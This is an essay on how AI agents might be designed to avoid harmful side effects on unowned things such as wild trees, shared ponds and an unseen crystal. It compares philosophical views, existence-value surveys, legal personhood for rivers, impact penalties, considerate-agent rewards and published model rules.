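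Routley used the example against a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do what they wish unless they harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man harms no other person and needn't harm himself. Routley held that the last man still acts wrongly, so the principle must be false. The example works equally well against the plain boundary rule, which has nearly the same form because it allows an agent to do anything that doesn't intrude on others.

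Because the man's fault might seem to lie in his pointless malice, Routley added an example about a last generation of people who know they can't have children. They kill the wild animals and fish and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep their minds off their extinction. Routley thought they behave badly too.

Later writers often connect the example with intrinsic value, the value a thing has apart from its usefulness. Mathews does so in a survey of the field. Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. Routley tentatively suggests widening the principle to forbid acts that would harm people "were they placed in the environment", but he found this "none too adequate".

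The last man example is most persuasive about living things. Even a painless death deprives an animal of the experiences it would have had, so a reader may disapprove of the last man out of concern for the animals. G. E. Moore's 1903 comparison is closer to the crystal. Henry Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to produce natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. By 1942 he had changed his mind and held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience.

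Routley's colleague Stanley Benn applied the example to art. He suggested that if the whole human species were doomed to die next Christmas Day, people who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same moment. Don Mannison replied that such examples only appeal to how a situation feels, and asked what anyone could say to a person who felt differently. In his view, a world without valuers has no values. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Richard and Val Routley reject attempts to secure a human-centred ethics by definition. They argue that a definition tying value to humans makes a substantive claim, which people are free to reject.

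J. Baird Callicott wrote in 1979 that he had been unable to find any major European ethical system that passes Routley's test. The philosopher Zach Weber made the test harder in a 2011 post on the blog Paraconsistent Mathematics. He imagined a last man who is the only person in any possible world, so that no one, even hypothetically, could give the trees their value. Weber thought anyone who condemns the original last man should condemn this one too.

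Mannison's objection matters less to the designer of a machine than to a moral philosopher. The designer only has to decide whether the machine should do something many people would condemn, and can do that without proving the intuition correct. The choice of rule then makes a large difference. A boundary around every living thing would protect the forest from a machine left running after the last person had died. Critch's account, which ties excessive impact to living and life-supporting systems, would cover the forest but not a crystal or dead stars.

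Relative reachability isn't defined in terms of people, so it would still apply after they were gone. But its protection would weaken with each species the machine wiped out, as it did with each broken vase among the hundred.

### Paying for places nobody visits

The villagers who treasure their crystal are still alive, so their case doesn't depend on whether things can have value when there is no one to value them. Economists use the term "existence value" for the value people place on something existing, apart from any use of it.

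The idea goes back to John Krutilla's 1967 paper *Conservation Reconsidered*. According to Resources' *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), most economists remember the paper for listing the reasons people value the environment, including that they may simply enjoy the existence of a unique landscape. Krutilla wrote that preserving a grand scenic wonder or a fragile ecosystem can be "a significant part of the real income of many individuals" (quoted in Banzhaf 2017). On this view, a person who will never see the place still becomes poorer when somebody destroys it.

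Because nobody buys or sells the existence of a landscape, economists estimate its worth by asking people what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation. Richard Bishop, Richard Carson and colleagues used it in a large study after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, which released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico (Kiderra, 2017, *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*). Interviewers told a random sample of American adults about the Gulf, the damage, and a programme that would prevent another such spill. Each respondent then voted for or against the programme at a one-time tax chosen at random from five amounts ranging from $15 to $435.

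The researchers conservatively estimated that the average household would pay $153. Multiplying that by the number of households, which must have been about 112 million, gives $17.2 billion. Kiderra reports 3,656 interviews, while Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) gives 3,646 respondents.

On the television programme Arizona Horizon, V. Kerry Smith, one of the researchers, described the $17.2 billion as the amount households would pay to prevent another spill like this one (quoted in W. P. Carey School of Business, 2017). That is more exact than press accounts, which called it a price tag on the damage. The figure includes more than existence value, because respondents read about lost recreation trips as well as dead birds and oiled marshes. The total therefore mixes the interests of people who use the Gulf with those of people who will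 never go there.

Many economists distrust such surveys because respondents don't have to pay the amounts they say they would. One check is whether people offer more to prevent more damage. Some respondents read a longer list of injuries, which added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. They were willing to pay more than the others, though not a lot more, according to Conversable Economist. The blog also notes that the estimate is close to the $20.8 billion required by the 2016 legal settlement, and raises the possibility that the survey's design leaned towards the likely legal result. Carson says that the estimates were available before the settlement, so the researchers didn't copy it. But the settlement may have reflected the estimates, so the agreement between the two figures is weak confirmation of either.

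A designer can use a survey like this to set the weight on something people treasure, and even faint concern adds up. If each of those 112 million households valued the crystal at one cent, the total would be about $1.1 million, compared with one minute of a robot's time. But respondents can only value what they have been told about. The corals and sea turtles entered the longer list after biologists had studied them. A survey couldn't put a price on the unknown crystal without first telling respondents that it exists.

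### Charging in case somebody cares

In the parcel robot example, no person will ever enter the cave, but a real robot wouldn't know that. Someone might open the cave in fifty years, or a geologist might want exactly that crystal. If the intact crystal would be worth 10,000 minutes of effort to such a person, then a chance of more than 1 in 10,000 that they will turn up justifies a one-minute detour.

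The robot also has a reason to wait. If it spares the crystal today, somebody can still decide to break it tomorrow, but nobody can restore it once it is shattered. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of undoing it. By that measure, footprints in the cave's dust are easy to undo and breaking the crystal is irreversible. Krutilla (1967) raised a similar concern about landscapes in an article for general readers, warning that industrial society had made large and often irreversible changes to American nature and that more unnecessary damage might follow.

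This argument doesn't cover Turner's stars, because nobody can come to care about something that has no possible connection to them, except by wishing it well from a distance. The designer also can't apply it to everything, because a robot that allowed for every preference somebody might have would do nothing. Armstrong said the same about always avoiding the bucket.

Routley's abandoned suggestion points to a way of limiting which changes count. A designer could treat two states as different only if a person placed there could notice the difference or be harmed by it, and then set the penalty by how hard the change is to undo. A visitor could tell a crystal from a heap of shards, would go thirsty without the spring, and would find the last man's world dead. These changes would all count, even if no visitor ever came. An odourless poison would also count because it could harm a visitor, but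 the exact positions of air molecules would not. The designer could then protect the forest after the last person's death without first deciding whether Moore or Mannison was right about value.

The test still leaves choices to the designer. An imaginary visitor would notice that the stars had been jumbled only by comparing them with an old star map, so the penalty would depend on whether the designer gives the visitor one. The test would not protect the dead husband's bath water in Armstrong's bucket, because no visitor could tell it from any other water. The penalty would have to account for his widow's attachment to it some other way.

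## Combining owner-based and world-based protection

### Giving a river a boundary of its own

A boundary rule does not protect things that have no owner, so a designer can treat them as if they were owners. Critch does this with the park, describing its edge with the same mathematics as a person's skin. Once the designer adds the park, the forest or the pond to the list of protected systems, the robot may enter or alter it only with permission.

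Lawyers had this idea long before AI researchers. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and other natural objects. The law already gave rights to companies and ships, which can't speak for themselves either. Under his proposal, a friend of a threatened forest could ask a court to appoint a guardian, as courts do for people who can no longer manage their own affairs. The guardian could sue on the forest's behalf, and any damages would go towards restoring it. Stone said he could judge when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could judge whether the United States wanted to appeal a ruling, which was his answer to the objection that nobody knows what a forest wants. He still accepted that people could cut down trees.

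New Zealand's parliament did something similar for the Whanganui River in 2017, to settle a claim that the river's Māori tribes had pursued for over a century. The Te Awa Tupua Act makes the whole river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person. Two people, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, share the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face", and give or refuse consent on its behalf.

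The Act creates no new rights to the water or the fish, so it does not give the river control over what is inside it. It also leaves existing private property rights alone, and a hydroelectric scheme that had diverted water from the headwaters for decades could carry on. A boundary rule copied from the Act would specify whom a robot must ask before building on the parts of the riverbed that the river now owns, but it would not limit how much water the robot could pump out.

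In any version of this repair, consent has to come from people. Critch's test for consent is whether an agent's own way of making decisions opened its boundary, and a river has no way of making decisions. For a commons, the guardian's consent largely determines what the rule allows. A hook enters the village pond every time someone fishes, so without consent the rule would forbid all fishing. If a guardian allows one fish every two steps, which is the most the pond can replace, the boundary becomes a quota, and the robot only has to obey a limit that someone else has calculated.

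This works for the pond, and for any wild forest or spring that people know about and care enough to appoint a guardian for. It fails for the unknown crystal because nobody can appoint a guardian for something nobody has found, even though a legislature could make a crystal a legal person as easily as a company. For the last person's forest, the rule is too strict. Once everyone is dead, no one can give consent, so the rule would keep out a machine that came to put out a fire.

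Protected systems can also harm one another. If the river is about to flood a house, the robot may have to dig a channel through the riverbank to save the house. A rule that protects both boundaries equally gives the robot no way to choose, and the guardians may not answer in time.

### A short list of protected goods

The designer can instead leave the boundaries around people as they are and add separate requirements for whatever those boundaries don't contain, such as the clean water and clean air that Lakin and Dalrymple agreed on. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin expected the other items to form "a tractably small set".

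The designer writes a condition on the resource itself, such as a limit of 100 grams of toxin a day in the river, and the robot rejects any plan that would break it. The condition applies to the total, so it can catch a thousand small discharges that would each be harmless. A similar condition can protect sunlight, but only if someone includes it.

Neither Lakin nor Dalrymple gave a test for what belongs on the list, and without one it will grow. Critch's account of when an AI has done "enough" suggests a test. For many tasks, that means enough to keep a living or life-supporting system working, such as enough food for a person. A designer could list only the goods that people's bodies would fail without, which are water, air, food, sunlight, a tolerable temperature and not much else. The test would also help set the limits, since the river would have to stay clean enough to drink.

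But Critch also counts enough money for a business as an example. If the list must include everything businesses need to survive, it will include customers, credit and electricity, and the robot could hardly compete with anyone. The designer can keep the list short only by restricting the test to people's bodies, which again means deciding whose boundaries matter.

A list of necessities also misses part of what Dalrymple wanted. He hoped to write rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation, a division he took from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. To include humans in cooperation, he suggested using boundaries to find them in the AI's model of the world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI could predict them so well that it would otherwise model them as part of the environment. He said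 he hadn't thought much about this direction. Including humans in cooperation matters for unowned resources, because people can have clean air and water and still have no say in who takes the rest of the solar system.

The list fails as Amodei and colleagues predicted, because nobody can name everything in advance. The wild tree isn't a necessity, and the crystal certainly isn't. The designer could add a broad entry, such as "anything that nobody can replace", which would cover the crystal. But the robot would then need a way to measure what is replaceable, which would turn the list back into an impact measure.

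Listing a good only prevents use beyond its limit. If the river can safely take 100 grams of a pollutant a day, a single factory robot may discharge 99 grams and leave almost nothing for the other factories. The limit protects the people who drink from the river, but it doesn't divide the river's capacity fairly among the factories.

### Charging for what other agents lose

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the robot itself can still do, so a robot that locks a neighbour out and keeps the key may incur no penalty. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives a similar example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where it can still reach the object but shorter agents can't. The paper therefore defines a side effect by its consequences for others. A robot's plan has a "goal side effect" on an agent if the agent could have achieved some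 goal before the robot carried out the plan but can't afterwards.

One test used a small grid world in which a robot truck leaves oil on every square it crosses. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares, and the truck can clean up to three of them. An ordinary planning program changed 17 facts about the world and made all three of the animals' possible goals unreachable. Minimizing the number of changed facts reduced it to 13 but did not help the animals, which still lost all three goals. A third program minimized the number of lost goals instead, and the animals lost only one. It took 38 seconds to find its plan, compared with half a second for the ordinary program.

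Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, applied the idea to agents that learn from rewards. When the robot finishes its task and leaves the world in state s′, its reward for the last step is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the robot's own reward and γ discounts later rewards. Each value function V gives the total reward another agent can expect to collect starting from s′, and P(V) is the probability the designer assigns to V. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the relative weights of the robot's own reward and everyone else's. In another version, the designer replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the value of V at the starting state. The robot then loses points for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

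In one experiment, two agents both need the only key to a factory. With α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never finish its task. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, but doing so prevents a loss of 90 points for the second, so any α₂ above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it.

For unowned resources, this repair handles the fenced waterhole well. Locking the gate stops a traveller who needs the water from reaching it, so the penalty applies immediately, even if the robot can still open the gate. The repair is also a way to calculate Locke's "enough, and as good", since the robot's model now includes the people who will need the trees.

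The calculation can still go wrong because Klassen and colleagues check each goal separately, starting from the state the robot leaves behind. Suppose three villagers will each need one tree. The robot can fell nine of the ten wild trees without causing a goal side effect, because each villager, considered alone, could still take the last one. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for a sequence of goals. A designer can avoid the problem by using a single value function for the three villagers together, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow. Felling the eighth tree would then be the first to count as a side effect, because it leaves only two trees for the three villagers.

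The same repair prevents most of the damage to a commons. A robot that fishes for one household but gives the other four equal weight counts all 2 points that the village loses when it takes an extra fish, not just its household's share, so it won't take a fish worth 1 point. Like the impact penalty, though, this repair doesn't deter four robots that reach for the last three fish at once.

Some effects count even if nobody notices them. The hidden spring counts if the robot can foresee the drought, because the villagers will have less water whether or not they learn why. The treasured crystal counts if the designer includes the villagers' wish that it should exist. The unknown crystal doesn't count because no agent's prospects depend on it, so the robot will break it to save a minute, however high the designer sets α₂.

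Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would include "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways" among the others whose wellbeing the agent considers. A designer could also give the cave a value function. But somebody has to decide what that function rewards, just as somebody has to consent on the river's behalf, and the paper leaves open how to obtain realistic value functions even for people. The paper also notes that different agents may receive rewards on very different scales, so a villager whose value function uses larger numbers would have more influence over the robot than the others.

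A robot that is penalized for harm to others will also restrict what other people do if it cares enough about its neighbours. In one of the paper's examples, three agents are walking to an exit, and one of them loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. If the first agent has a caring coefficient of 1 for the garden's owner, it goes around the garden. If the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to go around as well. A rule against the robot's own crossings would never lead it to build the fence.

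### Barring crossings and pricing the rest

The designer can also keep both original rules and apply them in order. The robot first discards every plan that crosses somebody's boundary, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest reward minus an impact penalty.

In the village with four things that can change, the relative reachability penalty was 0.5 each for the vase, the tree and the crystal, and 0.75 for emptying the pond. Suppose the penalty's weight is 10 and the gains now differ. Breaking the vase is worth 20 points, the tree's timber 8, and the shortcut through the crystal 3. Selling all the fish in the pond is worth 6 points, but selling only some of them is worth nothing.

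| Action | Gain | Cost | Penalty alone | Bar alone | Bar, then penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 20 | 5 | Does it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fell the tree | 8 | 5 | Does it | Does it | Does it |
| Shatter the crystal | 3 | 5 | Leaves it | Does it | Leaves it |
| Empty the pond | 6 | 7.5 | Leaves it | Does it | Leaves it |

Only the combination spares the vase, the crystal and the pond while letting the robot use the tree. No single weight could do the same, because it would have to be above 40 to outweigh a gain of 20 and protect the vase, but below 16 to let the robot cut down a tree worth 8.

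Critch argues for keeping the two parts separate in this way. He describes many human jobs as having a goal, which is what the worker should achieve, and a scope, which is what the worker may consider and use in achieving it. He thinks it would be a mistake to combine the two into one objective by turning the scope into a penalty, even though mathematicians can often replace a limit with a penalty that leads to the same choice. A scope limits how the work is done as well as its outcome, and sometimes even what the worker should think about. The village example gives a practical reason too, since a penalty protects the vase only if the designer knows the most the robot could ever gain by breaking it.

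The table lists each penalty for the undamaged village, but relative reachability penalties shrink as the damage adds up. Once the robot has felled the tree, the penalty for shattering the crystal is only 2.5 points, less than the 3 it gains, and the penalty for then emptying the pond is about 1.9. All three acts together earn the robot 17 points and incur about 9.4 in penalties, leaving it with 7.6 instead of the 3 it would get from felling the tree alone. Under the layered rule with the ordinary penalty, the robot therefore spares only the vase.

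To prevent this, the designer can put a fixed weight on each thing, as Krakovna suggested with sets of states. Losing the last state with a standing tree then always adds a penalty of 5, and the same goes for the crystal. Emptying the pond always adds 7.5. The table is then correct whatever order the robot acts in, but the designer has to list the tree, the crystal and the pond.

With fixed penalty weights, the layered rule gives a usable answer in all three hard cases, though not always a good one. It lets the robot use up an unowned thing if the gain is large enough, which suits the tree. It protects the crystal, even though no one will ever see it, but only if the robot's model includes the crystal and the gain is less than 5. It protects the pond from one robot but not from four fishing together, since each robot's penalty is still zero.

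The penalty also doesn't reflect who depends on a thing. If the state description records the hidden spring as either full or drained, with the same weight as the crystal, the penalty for draining it is 5, and the robot will drain it for a gain of 8 even though a village will have to move away. A designer could set the penalty in two parts, with a small fixed amount for any irreversible change and a further amount for what other agents lose. The penalty would then be 5 for the crystal and much more for the spring. Like the considerate agent, the robot would need value functions, but only for things that people use.

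The bar needs some tolerance. Critch's electrician might overhear a customer talking on the phone about a television series and chime in with a joke. This crosses a boundary slightly, but nobody should mind. A strict bar would also stop the robot from walking past the porch, because there is always some chance it will stumble into the vase. The designer has to allow a small probability of crossing, and the risk adds up over repeated trips. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 per trip, a robot that makes a thousand trips at that limit has a 63% chance of breaking something. A limit on the total over all trips would be safer, but the robot would have to stay at home once it had used up its risk allowance.

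Critch's idea of scope suggests a stricter standard. The parcel robot's job is to carry a parcel along the trail, and it doesn't include using timber, fish or crystals. A robot limited to its scope would leave all three alone whatever they were worth, and nobody would have to own them or put a price on them. This protects things the robot might deliberately use, but not the spring, because walking is within the scope and the rock cracks under an ordinary step. The robot would also have to go back and ask if a fallen tree blocked the only route.

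### Published rules for deployed models

AI companies now publish rules for their models' behavior that combine both kinds of protection but rely on the model's judgement instead of a calculated penalty. The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, contains several owner-based rules. Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorized it to do, and should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. The text also says Claude should not seek power in unauthorized ways, which limits what it may take even when no particular person loses anything.

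Other passages are world-based. The constitution asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing to ask a human is most likely to be worth the delay. It also asks Claude to respect what it inherits and can't replace, including in the natural world, and take care not to break it casually. That would cover the wild tree and arguably the crystal, since it depends on whether a thing can be replaced, not on who owns it. But the constitution doesn't specify how many minutes of work a crystal is worth. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

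OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This resembles the layered rule, which first prohibits some actions and then weighs consequences. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people an action affects, as the considerate agent does.

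The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Users can override user-level rules, but nobody outside OpenAI can override root-level ones. The firmest rules mostly protect people. OpenAI (2025) listed red lines against using its models for violence, persecution or mass surveillance, among other things, and the new version leaves them unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new text says the root level is also for rules against exposing private personal information or breaking the law.

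According to its change log, OpenAI has moved its main rule on side effects, "Control and communicate side effects," from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The rule is mainly world-based, because it applies to effects whether or not they affect somebody's property. The 2025 version gives the example of a user who asks a model to clean up the desktop and loses every file. The files belong to the user, who has given the model access, so a boundary rule might not prohibit deleting them.

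Letting users waive the side-effects rule makes sense for their own files, since they are the ones who lose them. It makes less sense for a wild tree or a shared pond, because others are affected too. The root-level rules would still apply if felling the tree were illegal, but if felling it were legal and harmed nobody in particular, the user's instruction could remove the tree's protection under the side-effects rule.

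Another rule on side effects stays at the root level. Unless explicitly told otherwise, a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, because if an action's side effects are real, its direct effects must be too. Under the rule, an agent can't dismiss harm on the grounds that the people in its task don't exist. An agent that finds a sealed cave in a village that may be simulated can't use that uncertainty as a reason to break the crystal.
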